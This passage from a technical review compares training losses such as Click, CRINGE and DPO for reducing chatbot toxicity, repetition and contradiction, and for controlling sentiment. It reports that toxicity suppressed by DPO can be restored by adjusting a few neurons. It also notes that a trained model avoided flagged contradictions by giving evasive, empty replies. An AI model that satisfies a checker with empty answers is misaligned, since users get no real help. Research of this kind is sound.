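To test the prediction, they ranked the pairs in a large preference dataset by this score and trained models on subsets of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. The log probability of the wanted samples fell further as the subset's score increased, but it rose in the lowest-scoring subsets. Two other measures of similarity, including edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other), did not predict displacement.

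#### When training to refuse produces compliance

The most serious case involved two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests. Razin and colleagues had each model generate two replies to every request, labelled refusals as preferable, and used a reward model to break ties. Both replies were refusals for more than 70% of the requests, so most pairs ranked one refusal above another, much like preferring "No" to "Never". After DPO, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It fell by similar amounts on held-out requests. Refusal was the only training goal, so a trade-off with helpfulness cannot explain the drop.

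Their remedy was to train on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores, after correcting the scores for length because longer unwanted samples tend to score higher. DPO on these pairs raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Adding a cross-entropy term on the full dataset also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well as keeping 5%, but the refusal rate fell again when they kept more.

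#### Does this apply to Click?

The mathematical analysis covers SLiC's loss, which is also the contrastive part of Click. Click has some protection because its pairs always contain one wanted and one unwanted sample, so it never trains on two acceptable replies. Its cross-entropy term adds only indirect protection, because that term uses text other than the wanted samples in the pairs.

Some evidence suggests that acceptable text still loses probability. In Click's repetition test, perplexity on human-written encyclopedia text was 31.8, compared with 24.2 for a model trained with cross-entropy alone, so each token was on average about 24% less probable. Zheng and colleagues suggest that Click spreads probability over more next tokens, which would be a natural side effect of breaking up loops. Klein and Nabi's contrastive perplexity also made clean text somewhat less likely.

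These results complicate the case for closely matched pairs. Click matches samples by likelihood, but samples with similar likelihoods need not have similar representations inside the network. A polite sentence and a rude version of it probably do have similar representations, at least in part. The safest pair would have similar likelihoods but clearly different internal representations of the attribute.

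### The squeezing effect

A second explanation concerns how probable the unwanted text was to begin with. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) shows that when training lowers the log probability of one token in a softmax, that token's score falls and the scores of all other tokens rise in proportion to their own probabilities, so the most probable of them gains most.

The table applies one such step to two invented distributions, one in which the unwanted token is already unlikely and one in which it is the most likely token.

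| Token | Unlikely unwanted token | Likely unwanted token |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted token | 0.010 → 0.002 | 0.900 → 0.886 |
| First alternative | 0.900 → 0.958 | 0.050 → 0.057 |
| Second alternative | 0.050 → 0.023 | 0.040 → 0.045 |
| Third alternative | 0.040 → 0.018 | 0.010 → 0.011 |

In the first case, the unwanted token loses only 0.008, but the most probable token gains 0.058. Most of that gain comes from two acceptable alternatives, which lose more than half of their probability. In the second case, every alternative gains. Ren and Sutherland call the first pattern the squeezing effect. They prove that the unwanted token always loses probability and that the most probable of the other tokens always gains it. They also find that squeezing tends to be worse when the distribution is more peaked and when the unwanted token is less likely.

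In a contrastive loss, the wanted sample cancels this effect at the position where the two samples diverge, but only partly at later positions.

Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. During DPO on replies that other models or people had written, every kind of reply they tracked became less likely, including the wanted replies and their paraphrases. To find where the probability had gone, they summed the log probabilities of the model's most probable next token at each position of the wanted reply. This total rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. The wanted replies had gained less during cross-entropy training, from −130 to −90. A model that puts so much probability on its top tokens may start to repeat phrases, so a loss meant to suppress unwanted text could encourage repetition.

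One counterintuitive fix is to train on the unwanted replies as well as the wanted ones during the cross-entropy stage, so that DPO no longer pushes down text that is already improbable. Before DPO, the resulting model was slightly worse than the usual one, winning 47% of comparisons. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. Applying this fix to toxicity would mean first training the model to write insults.

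Click gets some of the same benefit by sampling its unwanted text from the model, so the text is fairly likely from the start. But a reply that is likely as a whole may still contain one unlikely insult, and the contrastive loss pushes hardest on tokens like that. The advantage of likely unwanted samples is also uncertain, since the programming experiments in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* suggested the opposite.

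Later work extends the analysis to other kinds of training. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) describes squeezing in models that process images as well as text. It attributes the effect to "easy negatives", unwanted samples that the model already finds unlikely. DPO gives pairs containing these samples less weight, but often still too much. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* applies the same analysis to GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and derives a score for spotting harmful tokens before each update.

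### DPO-Shift

*DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) changes the loss instead of the data. It multiplies the unwanted sample's change in log likelihood, relative to the reference model, by a factor f between 0 and 1 before comparing it with the wanted sample's change.

If the log likelihoods of the wanted and unwanted samples both fall by 30, DPO's loss stays at 0.69. With f at 0.9 and β at 0.1, the unwanted sample's fall counts as only 27 and the loss rises to 0.85, so training penalizes a joint fall.

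The drawback is weaker separation between the samples. Yang, Jiang and colleagues show that, after one training step, the wanted sample's gain over ordinary DPO and the expected loss in separation are both proportional to 1 − f. Both results depend on how similar the two samples' gradients are. In their test data, the wanted sample would gain for 71% of pairs, and separation would weaken for 82%. A value of f close to 1 therefore gives the best compromise. Setting f to 1.05 made a model produce unreadable text.

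With f at 0.95, DPO-Shift gave a perplexity of 4.5 on unseen wanted replies, compared with 19.0 after ordinary DPO. The improvement in the models' own answers was much smaller. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4o grades answers to a set of questions, the best of 16 settings raised Llama 3 8B from 6.51 to 6.74 and Qwen 2 7B from 6.88 to 7.04. Only 7 of the 16 settings beat DPO on Llama and 3 on Qwen, so some of this improvement could be luck in choosing the setting. DPO-Shift clearly keeps wanted text likely, but a model can still write good answers of its own after particular reference answers become much less likely.

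### What Click pays in fluency and diversity

On the toxicity task, Zheng and colleagues found that raising either Click's weight α or its margin γ reduced toxicity and slightly increased output perplexity. They suspect a trade-off between lowering the probability of unwanted samples and preserving the model's general language ability.

Increasing the number of pairs per prompt from one to five generally did not reduce toxicity further, but it lowered output perplexity. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the extra wanted samples were mostly text to which the model already assigned high probability, so training on them led it to write more text of that kind.

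They also ran a second round, in which the trained model wrote new samples and was then trained on them. For comparison, the next table includes the chatbot fine-tuned on non-toxic text.

| Model | Chance of a toxic reply in 25 | Output perplexity | Dist-2 | Dist-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic text | 0.450 | 5.23 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Click, one round | 0.084 | 6.48 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
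| Click, two rounds | 0.056 | 7.71 | 0.47 | 0.54 |

Compared with fine-tuning, one round of Click cut the chance of a toxic reply by 0.366 and added 1.25 to output perplexity. A second round cut the chance by only another 0.028 but reduced fluency about as much, adding another 1.23 to perplexity. Diversity rose after the first round and fell slightly after the second. The second round may still be worthwhile where a single toxic reply would be very harmful.

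### Is the unwanted text gone or only avoided?

A model that no longer writes insults may still be able to write them. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) examined this in GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers of 4,096 neurons each. An active neuron adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state, which makes certain words more likely.

They first trained a probe to recognise toxic comments from the model's internal activity, then looked for neurons whose vectors pointed in the same direction as the probe. Many of these vectors made swear words or insults more likely. Subtracting one of them from the last layer's activity during generation lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, which confirmed that the vectors contributed to toxic output.

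Next, they trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations of sentences from Wikipedia. They had prepared 24,576 pairs, but training converged after about 6,000. On prompts chosen to provoke extremely toxic text, the model's toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, while perplexity on ordinary text rose only from 21.7 to 23.3.

The toxic vectors had hardly changed. Every set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version. Instead, many tiny changes in earlier layers had shifted the internal state so that it activated the toxic neurons less. Lee and colleagues then made seven of these neurons easier to activate. Toxicity returned to 0.458, slightly above its original level, and perplexity did not rise.

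#### A wider spread of small changes

Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, later revised part of this account in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024). They studied GPT-2 medium and three larger models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. In each original model, they set the toxic neurons to the activity levels they had after DPO and measured how much of DPO's improvement this reproduced. Adjusting the 256 neurons most closely aligned with toxicity reproduced 24% of the improvement in GPT-2, but only 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B and 3.1% in Llama-3.1-8B.

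The rest came from small changes across the network. Just over half of the neurons shifted away from toxicity, and the others towards it. When Yang, Sondej and colleagues copied only the helpful shifts into the original models, toxicity fell further than with DPO in two models and nearly as far in the other two. They conclude that DPO hides the harmful abilities only superficially, so a small disturbance in many places could bring them back. This changes the explanation of where suppression happens but supports the earlier conclusion that the ability remains.

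Both groups suspect that the penalty for drifting from the reference model causes these thinly spread changes. Click has no such penalty, so its changes may look different. Neither group tested it.

#### Trying to erase the difference

Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, try to remove information about toxicity from the model instead of training it to avoid toxic text. Their method, REPO, trains a small classifier to predict from the model's internal activity at each token whether the text is toxic, while training the language model to make the classifier fail. A second loss term keeps the model's predictions on non-toxic text close to those of the reference model.

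This resembles the probe penalty that Wehner and Fritz tried with little success, but their probe was frozen, and a newly trained probe could still detect toxicity afterwards. REPO's classifier keeps training, so the model cannot get around it just by slightly changing how it represents toxicity. On prompts from the same dataset as the training pairs, GPT-2 small averaged a toxicity score of 0.096 after REPO and 0.151 after DPO. Sepahvand and colleagues also report that REPO was more robust to hostile prompts and to further training designed to restore the toxicity.

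#### Learning from penalised text

Penalising a text can even teach the model that text. A 2023 experiment used DPO to train Pythia-160M, a small open model, to make certain random 16-token passwords very unlikely after the word "regular". To do this, the model had to memorise them. Further training then rewarded the model for producing 95% of these passwords after the word "reverse". The remaining 5% had appeared only as penalised examples, yet after "reverse" the model gave their tokens a probability about 13% higher than chance.

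The effect was small, appeared only in some models, and depended on freezing half of the network during part of training. But it was consistent over eight runs. Developers therefore have some reason to keep private information out of unwanted samples, even though the loss makes those samples less likely in their original context.

### When the label function is biased

A contrastive loss may also remove probability from text that nobody meant to suppress. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that Click may inherit its classifiers' tendency to overestimate toxicity in text that mentions minority identities.

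A modest bias in the classifier can have a large effect. Suppose it wrongly flags 30% of harmless sentences that mention a certain group and 5% of other harmless sentences. The odds of a harmless sentence counting as wanted are then 70 to 30 if it mentions the group and 95 to 5 if it does not, so the first odds are about one-eighth of the second. Under the formula that Pan and colleagues derived for DPO, with β at 0.5, the effect on the ideal model is the square of this ratio, which makes harmless sentences about the group about 66 times less likely relative to other harmless sentences. Real training stops well short of the ideal, and Click's loss is different, but the probabilities still shift in the same direction.

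People in the group would be harmed in two ways. The model would avoid harmless statements about them. If the classifier also flagged words or dialect they use among themselves, the model would become less likely to write as they do.

Standard tests could miss this harm or score it as an improvement. When the same classifier labels the samples and grades the results, a model that stops mentioning the group gets a better toxicity score. Zheng and colleagues cite their human evaluation as a check on classifier bias, but a bland reply that never mentions a group can still do well with raters who judge offensiveness, fluency and relevance. A direct test would compare how often the model mentions each group in harmless text before and after training.

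## How well have these losses worked on toxicity, repetition and contradiction?

Zheng and colleagues found that Click reduced toxicity and repetition more than any method they compared it with. Their toxicity results are hard to reconcile with an earlier paper on CRINGE, in which CRINGE and unlikelihood both appeared to work far better than they did in the Click paper.

### Click's toxicity test

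Zheng and colleagues trained BlenderBot, a chatbot with 365 million parameters, on the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset, in which people try to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. Each trained model wrote 25 replies to every conversation in the test set, and a classifier checked whether any of the 25 was toxic.

| Method | Chance of a toxic reply in 25 | Dist-2 | Dist-3 | Output perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
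| Fine-tuning on non-toxic text | 0.450 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 5.23 |
| Unlikelihood | 0.453 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 6.32 |
| CRINGE | 0.437 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 9.06 |
| DExperts | 0.303 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 8.92 |
| GeDi | 0.187 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 7.10 |
| Director | 0.164 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 7.93 |
| Click | 0.084 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 6.48 |

Director adds a second output layer to the model. This layer is trained on labelled replies to score each candidate token, and its scores adjust the probabilities during generation. Director came closest to Click on toxicity, followed by GeDi, but both produced much less varied replies. Click's replies were the most varied, and only fine-tuning and unlikelihood had lower output perplexity.

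Unlikelihood and CRINGE, the two losses that penalise individual tokens, did hardly any better than fine-tuning. On the validation set they did slightly worse, at 0.510 and 0.512 compared with 0.507 for fine-tuning.

Human judges also rated Click's replies less toxic than those of the other methods, though they did not compare Click with fine-tuning. They saw little difference in fluency. The widest gap was with CRINGE, where they found Click's reply more fluent in 24% of comparisons and CRINGE's in 19%. CRINGE's output perplexity was 40% higher than Click's, so a perplexity gap of that size apparently had little effect on how fluent the replies seemed to readers.

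The classifier that measured toxicity agreed with human labels on only 82.1% of the test utterances. Random errors could not easily produce the large gap between 0.084 and 0.453. Systematic errors are a greater concern, because Click learned from the same classifier's labels on the model's own replies.

### CRINGE's own test

Adolphs and colleagues started with a 400-million-parameter version of BlenderBot and trained it on labelled comments and conversations, including the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue data. They then tested how it replied to toxic comments from Wikipedia users. The table shows the percentage of replies classified as safe by a trained classifier and by Perspective API.

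| Method | Safe, trained classifier | Safe, Perspective API |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 59.4 | 77.2 |
| Unlikelihood | 86.7 | 93.8 |
| Director | 95.2 | 100.0 |
| CRINGE, one round | 94.5 | 97.5 |
| CRINGE, two rounds | 99.9 | 99.9 |

CRINGE training did not harm the model's ordinary conversation. On a separate set of harmless dialogues, the overlap between its replies and human ones rose from 15.9 to 16.6, on a scale from 0 to 100, after two rounds of training.

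### Can both papers be right?

The two papers' results for CRINGE are compatible because they measure different things. Adolphs and colleagues found that 94.5% of CRINGE's replies were safe. In Click's test, Zheng and colleagues generated 25 replies per prompt, and CRINGE gave at least one toxic reply to 43.7% of prompts. Between 1.7% and 43.7% of all those replies were therefore toxic, depending on how many of the 25 were toxic for each failed prompt. That puts the share of safe replies between 56% and 98%, a range that includes 94.5%. A model with a 5.5% chance of writing a toxic reply each time would fail on about 76% of prompts under Click's measure.

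Click's test was also harder because of how the models generated text. Adolphs and colleagues used beam search, which keeps several promising partial replies and returns one of the most likely complete ones. Zheng and colleagues picked each token at random from the more probable ones, so an insult could appear even if the most likely reply was polite.

The prompts may matter too. A stock answer works for almost any openly abusive comment, and CRINGE's published examples include "I'm sorry you feel that way" in reply to two different insults. People trying to trap a chatbot often ask for its opinion on a sensitive subject, so a safe reply may depend more on the question. Adolphs and colleagues did not measure how varied the replies to toxic comments were.

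The methods also differ in where their training samples come from. In each paper, the method that the trained classifier scored best had learned from that classifier's labels on the model's own replies. CRINGE does this in its second round, and Click does it from the start. Zheng and colleagues mention no second round for CRINGE in their test, and their versions of CRINGE and unlikelihood apparently learned only from the toxic replies in the dataset. Click's lead over them may therefore come partly from its training samples rather than its sequence-level loss.

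Using the same classifier for training and testing cannot explain all of CRINGE's success. Perspective API, which was not used in training, also rated 99.9% of the replies safe after two rounds. But on Perspective API's ratings, CRINGE led unlikelihood by only 6 percentage points, compared with 13 on those of the classifier used in training, and Director did marginally better than CRINGE.

Adolphs and colleagues compared their methods with a model that had received no safety training, while Zheng and colleagues included one fine-tuned on non-toxic replies. Some of the rise from 59.4% may therefore come from the cross-entropy term on safe replies, which both unlikelihood and CRINGE include. Without a comparison model trained on safe replies alone, the CRINGE results do not show how much the penalties added.

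Zheng and colleagues also gave the penalties less weight. For CRINGE, they tried weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and chose 0.2, whereas Adolphs and colleagues tried weights from 0.5 to 5. A larger weight might have reduced toxicity further, but it might also have made CRINGE's output less fluent, and that output already had the highest perplexity in Click's test.

Director's results are hard to explain. Director and one round of CRINGE were almost level in CRINGE's paper, with 95.2% and 94.5% safe replies, but Director did far better in Click's test, with a toxicity of 0.164 against 0.437. Each paper tested both methods on the same prompts, and neither method needed the model's own samples. One possibility is that random sampling produces rare insults that beam search would avoid. Director can suppress such a token directly at each step, while CRINGE pushes it down only weakly if the alternative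 is much more likely. The small weight in Click's test could also explain the difference. Running both methods with both ways of generating text would help separate these explanations, but neither paper did this.

### Contradiction

Lists of bad words can't prevent contradictions, because whether a reply is contradictory depends on what the speaker said earlier. Adolphs and colleagues trained BlenderBot on DECODE, a dataset of dialogues with replies that people had labeled contradictory or consistent. A classifier judged 79.3% of the starting model's replies free of contradiction. This rose to 92.3% with unlikelihood, 94.7% with Director, 95.3% with one round of CRINGE and 96.5% with two. Two rounds of CRINGE thus cut the share of replies judged contradictory from 20.7% to 3.5%, mostly in the first round.

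The same classifier labelled the second-round samples and graded the replies, and this time there was no second judge. A model can also avoid contradicting itself by producing replies with very little content. In one example, the speaker is looking forward to gambling in Las Vegas. The starting model continues the speaker's part with a line about not gambling much. CRINGE instead produces "That's a good way to look at it!" and a question about hobbies. This reply is evasive, but it contains no contradiction for the classifier to penalize.

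In a third test, Adolphs and colleagues used about 22,000 conversations in which people had rated a chatbot's replies as good or bad. They trained a model with 2.7 billion parameters and measured how much its replies overlapped with human ones. The overlap score rose from 14.9 to 17.8 with CRINGE and to 17.5 with unlikelihood. On topics absent from the training data, however, the second round of CRINGE lowered the score from 18.4 to 17.8, below unlikelihood's 18.5. They suggest overfitting as a possible cause.

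### Repetition

To test repetition, Zheng and colleagues used GPT-2 Base (124 million parameters). Each model received the first 32 tokens of a Wikipedia passage and generated up to 128 more by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token and is especially prone to loops. The diversity score is the same one Click uses to label samples. MAUVE measures how close the distribution of generated text is to that of human text, and higher scores are better.

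| Method | Repeated two-token runs | Diversity | MAUVE | Perplexity on human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 69.2% | 0.04 | 0.03 | 24.23 |
| SimCTG | 67.4% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 23.82 |
| Quark | 39.9% | 0.35 | 0.74 | 26.22 |
| Unlikelihood | 24.1% | 0.61 | 0.69 | 28.57 |
| Click | 20.2% | 0.72 | 0.93 | 31.80 |

Click did best on every measure of the generated text, but its diversity was 0.72, and about 95% of human-written passages score above 0.75. SimCTG's developers pair it with contrastive search, whereas this test used greedy decoding, so its poor result is weak evidence about its usefulness.

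Unlikelihood training came much closer to Click's results on repetition than on toxicity. Click's lead depended on choosing its pairs carefully. With random pairs, its diversity score was only 0.43.

Among Quark, unlikelihood and Click, the methods that reduced repetition more also made human-written text less probable. This drop mostly reflected lower confidence rather than worse predictions, since Click's most probable token matched the actual next token almost as often as cross-entropy's did (38.8% compared with 39.6%).

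Human judges confirmed the improvement. They preferred Click's text overall in 39% of comparisons with unlikelihood, and unlikelihood's text in 25%. Against SimCTG, the split was 55% to 9%. The judges could not compare Click with Quark because Quark's generated text was not available.

### Does training in English help in other languages?

All the tests above were in English and used small models from 2019 to 2022. Newer studies, including work on contrastive perplexity and several studies of DPO, have tried contrastive training on larger models.

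Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, tested whether DPO on English pairs would also reduce toxicity in other languages. They trained six models on the pairs Lee and colleagues had prepared for GPT-2. Each model wrote 25 continuations per prompt for about 1,000 toxic prompts in each of 17 languages. Some prompts were professional translations from English, and others were written to reflect a particular culture. The table gives averages across the languages, with toxicity scored by Perspective API.

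| Model | Chance of a toxic continuation in 25 | Output perplexity | Dist-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT, 1.3B | 46.8% → 3.9% | 18.7 → 23.7 | 0.83 → 0.81 |
| BLOOM, 1.7B | 45.6% → 6.3% | 18.6 → 25.4 | 0.82 → 0.82 |
| BLOOM, 7.1B | 49.2% → 14.5% | 19.1 → 21.6 | 0.81 → 0.81 |
| Llama 2, 7B | 55.5% → 21.4% | 14.3 → 17.0 | 0.80 → 0.76 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 64.2% → 20.1% | 16.3 → 19.9 | 0.80 → 0.74 |
| Aya-23, 8B | 56.8% → 23.2% | 15.8 → 18.3 | 0.78 → 0.66 |

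Toxicity fell by more than half in every model, but fluency also suffered and Aya-23's output became clearly less varied. The larger models improved less, which Li and colleagues think is probably due to the training method rather than model size. They updated all the weights of the two smallest models, but for the larger ones they trained small add-on modules with less than 2% as many trainable parameters.

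The effect probably carries over between languages because the models use some of the same neurons to process toxic text in different languages. Using English data, Li and colleagues identified 36 neurons in mGPT, out of 196,608, that contributed to toxic output. Some of these neurons made words on the same theme more likely in several languages. Lowering the activity of all 36 reduced the average toxicity score across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. DPO also reduced these neurons' activity in every language, which extends Lee and colleagues' account of GPT-2.

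Toxicity in mGPT fell most in languages close to English, such as Spanish, Dutch and Swedish, and least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, which had the least training data of the 17 languages. The size of the reduction correlated at 0.73 with how well mGPT's internal representations matched sentences to their English translations.

In *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models*, Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen (2026) call the transfer of safety training between languages unreliable. They conclude that methods that work in English routinely do worse in languages with little training data or complex word forms. This is consistent with the 2024 results, which cover only languages that Perspective API supports and show weaker effects where data is scarcer. Li and colleagues also did not analyse how much culture-specific toxicity their training removed.

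According to the survey, detoxification may suppress dialect and references to identity, and may push less common languages toward generic, formal or English-like text. Dan and colleagues warn that progress is easy to overstate because the benchmarks differ in their languages, tasks and definitions of toxicity.

### Toxicity and faithfulness together

In *Paying Alignment Tax with Contrastive Learning*, Korkmaz, Nair and colleagues (2025) used summaries of Reddit posts to train models to avoid both toxic language and misreporting the source, since a polite summary can still be inaccurate. The "alignment tax" in the title is the loss of other abilities that often accompanies safety training.

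The wanted samples were human-written summaries and paraphrases of them, made by translating the summaries into German, French or Spanish and back. The unwanted samples included toxic rewrites, summaries with swapped names or numbers, and text to which another model assigned low confidence. For a post about a wrestler who took $30 from an eight-year-old, one unwanted summary changed the amount to $40.

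Like SimCTG, the method contrasts internal representations instead of sequence likelihoods. It averages the model's representations of the named entities in each summary, such as people and amounts, then pulls the averages for wanted summaries together and pushes those for unwanted ones away. The contrastive term has four times the weight of cross-entropy, and its weight rises by another half if a batch contains toxic text. In the table, both scores run from 0 to 1.

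| Model | Toxicity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.048 → 0.041 | 0.118 → 0.136 |
| Phi-2, 2.7B | 0.067 → 0.053 | 0.044 → 0.239 |
| Llama 2, 7B | 0.083 → 0.068 | 0.040 → 0.325 |

It was the only method in the comparison that improved both scores on all three models. But the reductions in toxicity were small, and much smaller than the variation in scores between individual summaries, which had standard deviations of 0.15 to 0.21. Counterfactual data augmentation, which balances the training text by altering references to gender, race or religion, reduced Llama 2's toxicity further, to between 0.021 and 0.030, but faithfulness fell slightly, from 0.040 to about 0.035.

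Much of the large gains in faithfulness might have come from ordinary training on the summaries rather than from the contrastive term. Korkmaz and colleagues compared their models, which had trained on about 18,000 pairs of posts and summaries, with unmodified base models.

### Training on the model's own rewrites

Modern chat models can often recognise toxic text even when they produce it. Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026), in *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, use this ability to make training pairs without human annotators or a separate classifier. Their method, self-reflective detoxification (SRD), works as follows:

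1. The model writes some text and flags the words in it that seem toxic. The 50 most frequent form a list of warning words.
2. The model writes new text. Whenever a listed word appears, the model checks whether the text so far is toxic.
3. If it is, the model rewrites the text politely and continues from the new version.
4. DPO trains the model to prefer each rewrite to the original.

The second check is necessary because the lists are crude. With a limit of five words, two of the four models' lists included "not".

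Zhang and colleagues took their prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-generated statements about social groups, many of them prejudiced without being openly abusive. They used 20,000 for training and 4,000 for testing. For comparison, they trained the same models on ParaDetox, which contains human-written rewrites of toxic sentences, and on DetoxLLM, whose pairs come from ChatGPT. The table shows the percentage of outputs that Perspective API scored as toxic.

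| Model | Before | ParaDetox | DetoxLLM | SRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.5 | 27.8 | 25.3 | 20.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 38.3 | 30.1 | 28.0 | 21.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 33.7 | 16.3 | 17.2 | 8.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37.1 | 33.6 | 30.7 | 13.7 |

This test avoids one weakness of Click's test, since the model labels the training samples but Perspective API grades the results. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of general knowledge, rose by 0.1 to 4.3 percentage points. The training made extremely toxic outputs rarer, but every model still produced at least one with a toxicity score above 90%. The rewriting instructions tell the model to avoid stereotypes but also to keep the core message, so some prejudice may survive in politer words that Perspective API does not detect.

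The comparison with the other datasets favours SRD in two ways. SRD's training and test prompts came from the same collection, and for two of the four models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 7B, Zhang and colleagues used a higher learning rate with SRD than with either of the other datasets. But SRD had the lowest learning rate with Llama 3 8B and still gave the best result, so the learning rate cannot explain all of its advantage.

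A test on ParaDetox prompts suggests that the benefit shrinks on unfamiliar data. Llama 3.2 3B gave toxic outputs for 9.2% of these prompts before training and 7.3% after SRD training on ToxiGen. SRD training on ParaDetox prompts lowered this to 6.4%. COUNT, a 2023 method that combines an unlikelihood penalty with a contrastive margin, reached 6.6%. The last two results differ by about 10 outputs in 4,000, so this test gives no clear reason to prefer DPO on the model's own rewrites over the older kind of penalty when human-written rewrites are available.

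## What happened when the losses were applied to sentiment?

Click got its best sentiment results when the prompt had the opposite sentiment to the target. It continued negative prompts with positive text, and positive prompts with negative text, far more often than any method Zheng and colleagues compared it with. On neutral prompts it did about as well as DExperts, but its text had a higher output perplexity.

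### The shared test

Liu and colleagues built the test for DExperts in 2021, and later papers have reused it. They took 100,000 prompts from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters, generated 25 continuations of each prompt, and a classifier labelled every continuation positive or negative. They kept 5,000 neutral prompts, with 12 or 13 positive continuations each; 2,500 negative prompts, with none; and 2,500 positive prompts, with 24 or 25.

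To test a steering method, researchers have the steered GPT-2 Large write 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt. The method's score is the average percentage of continuations with the target sentiment. Each method gets four scores, because researchers test both targets, positive and negative, on neutral prompts and on prompts with the opposite sentiment. Unmodified GPT-2 Large scores about 50% on neutral prompts and between 0% and 1% on opposite-sentiment prompts.

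The classifier is a small model trained on sentences from film reviews. It has no neutral class, so it has to label a continuation such as "at nine o'clock on Tuesday" as positive or negative. Some of the 50% on neutral prompts may therefore come from text with no clear sentiment, and a method can improve its score by making such text slightly more positive or negative.

Zheng and colleagues trained one version of Click for each target sentiment. The cross-entropy term used 4,963 positive or 4,650 negative sentences from film reviews. For the contrastive term, the model generated continuations of the first two tokens of each review sentence. Click was then tested on longer openings from the web.

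### Click's scores

The table includes three methods not yet described. PPLM uses a classifier's gradient to adjust the model's activations as it generates text. CTRL is a separate model trained with control codes, which here marked the text as a five-star or one-star review. DAPT continues cross-entropy training on the most positive or most negative 2% of web documents. Each score is the percentage of continuations with the target sentiment.

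| Method | Positive, from negative prompts | Positive, from neutral prompts | Output perplexity | Negative, from positive prompts | Negative, from neutral prompts | Output perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GPT-2 Large | 0.0 | 50.0 | 29.3 | 0.9 | 50.0 | 29.3 |
| PPLM | 8.7 | 52.7 | 142.1 | 10.3 | 61.0 | 181.8 |
| CTRL | 18.9 | 61.8 | 43.8 | 21.0 | 62.4 | 35.9 |
| DAPT | 14.2 | 77.2 | 30.5 | 12.6 | 66.7 | 32.9 |
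| Fine-tuning on reviews | 43.8 | 79.8 | 64.3 | 38.3 | 75.7 | 65.1 |
| GeDi | 26.8 | 86.0 | 58.4 | 60.4 | 91.3 | 84.1 |
| DExperts | 36.4 | 94.5 | 45.8 | 64.0 | 96.2 | 45.9 |
| Click | 85.8 | 96.7 | 57.4 | 90.6 | 95.4 | 51.5 |

On opposite-sentiment prompts, Click missed the target sentiment about a quarter as often as the best alternative. With a positive target, 14% of its continuations missed, compared with 56% for the fine-tuned model. With a negative target, 9% missed, compared with 36% for DExperts. On neutral prompts, Click led DExperts by 2 percentage points with a positive target and trailed it by 1 point with a negative one.

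Click's output perplexity was 25% higher than DExperts' with a positive target and 12% higher with a negative one. It was nearly twice that of unmodified GPT-2. The two methods' outputs were similarly diverse, with Click scoring slightly lower on Dist-2 and slightly higher on Dist-3.

Click made its largest gains in control on opposite-sentiment prompts, the hardest part of the test, so "partial success" understates its results there. The phrase does fit its fluency and its results on neutral prompts, where DExperts had left little room for improvement.

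Zheng and colleagues attribute the higher perplexity to a trade-off with control. A negative continuation of a positive prompt is unexpected, so a larger model will assign it a high perplexity even if it is well written. This probably explains some of the increase, but other things also raise perplexity. The fine-tuned model changed the sentiment of negative prompts about half as often as Click but still had a higher perplexity. Click's own perplexity rose sharply when its pairs were badly chosen, even though control got slightly worse.

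The perplexity figures are also averages over many continuations, so a few garbled ones can raise them a lot. Liu and colleagues found that this caused PPLM's very high figures. An average of 57 could mean that Click's text is usually a little odd or occasionally very odd.

### What human judges noticed

For each target sentiment, crowdworkers compared Click with four other methods on 100 prompts of the opposite sentiment. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that Click won and lost against DExperts and GeDi. The rest were ties.

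| Comparison | Closer to target sentiment | More fluent | More relevant to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive target, Click against DExperts | 46 to 20 | 26 to 27 | 27 to 22 |
| Positive target, Click against GeDi | 45 to 17 | 28 to 24 | 22 to 15 |
| Negative target, Click against DExperts | 54 to 14 | 23 to 20 | 25 to 24 |
| Negative target, Click against GeDi | 53 to 17 | 22 to 24 | 21 to 16 |

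The judges, like the classifier, rated Click better at controlling sentiment, and all of these differences were statistically significant. The judges saw almost no difference in fluency between Click and DExperts, despite the gap in perplexity.

The human evaluators and the classifier disagreed about the size of Click's lead over DExperts. If the evaluators had simply applied the classifier's labels, Click would have led by about 49 percentage points with a positive target and 27 with a negative one, but its actual leads were 26 and 40. Some of this mismatch is expected, because a person can prefer one of two positive texts while the classifier gives both the same label. The human results confirm that Click did better, but they are too coarse to confirm the classifier's percentages.

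The judges did not compare Click with the fine-tuned model, its closest rival on negative prompts. They also saw no neutral prompts, so only the classifier supports the small differences on those prompts.

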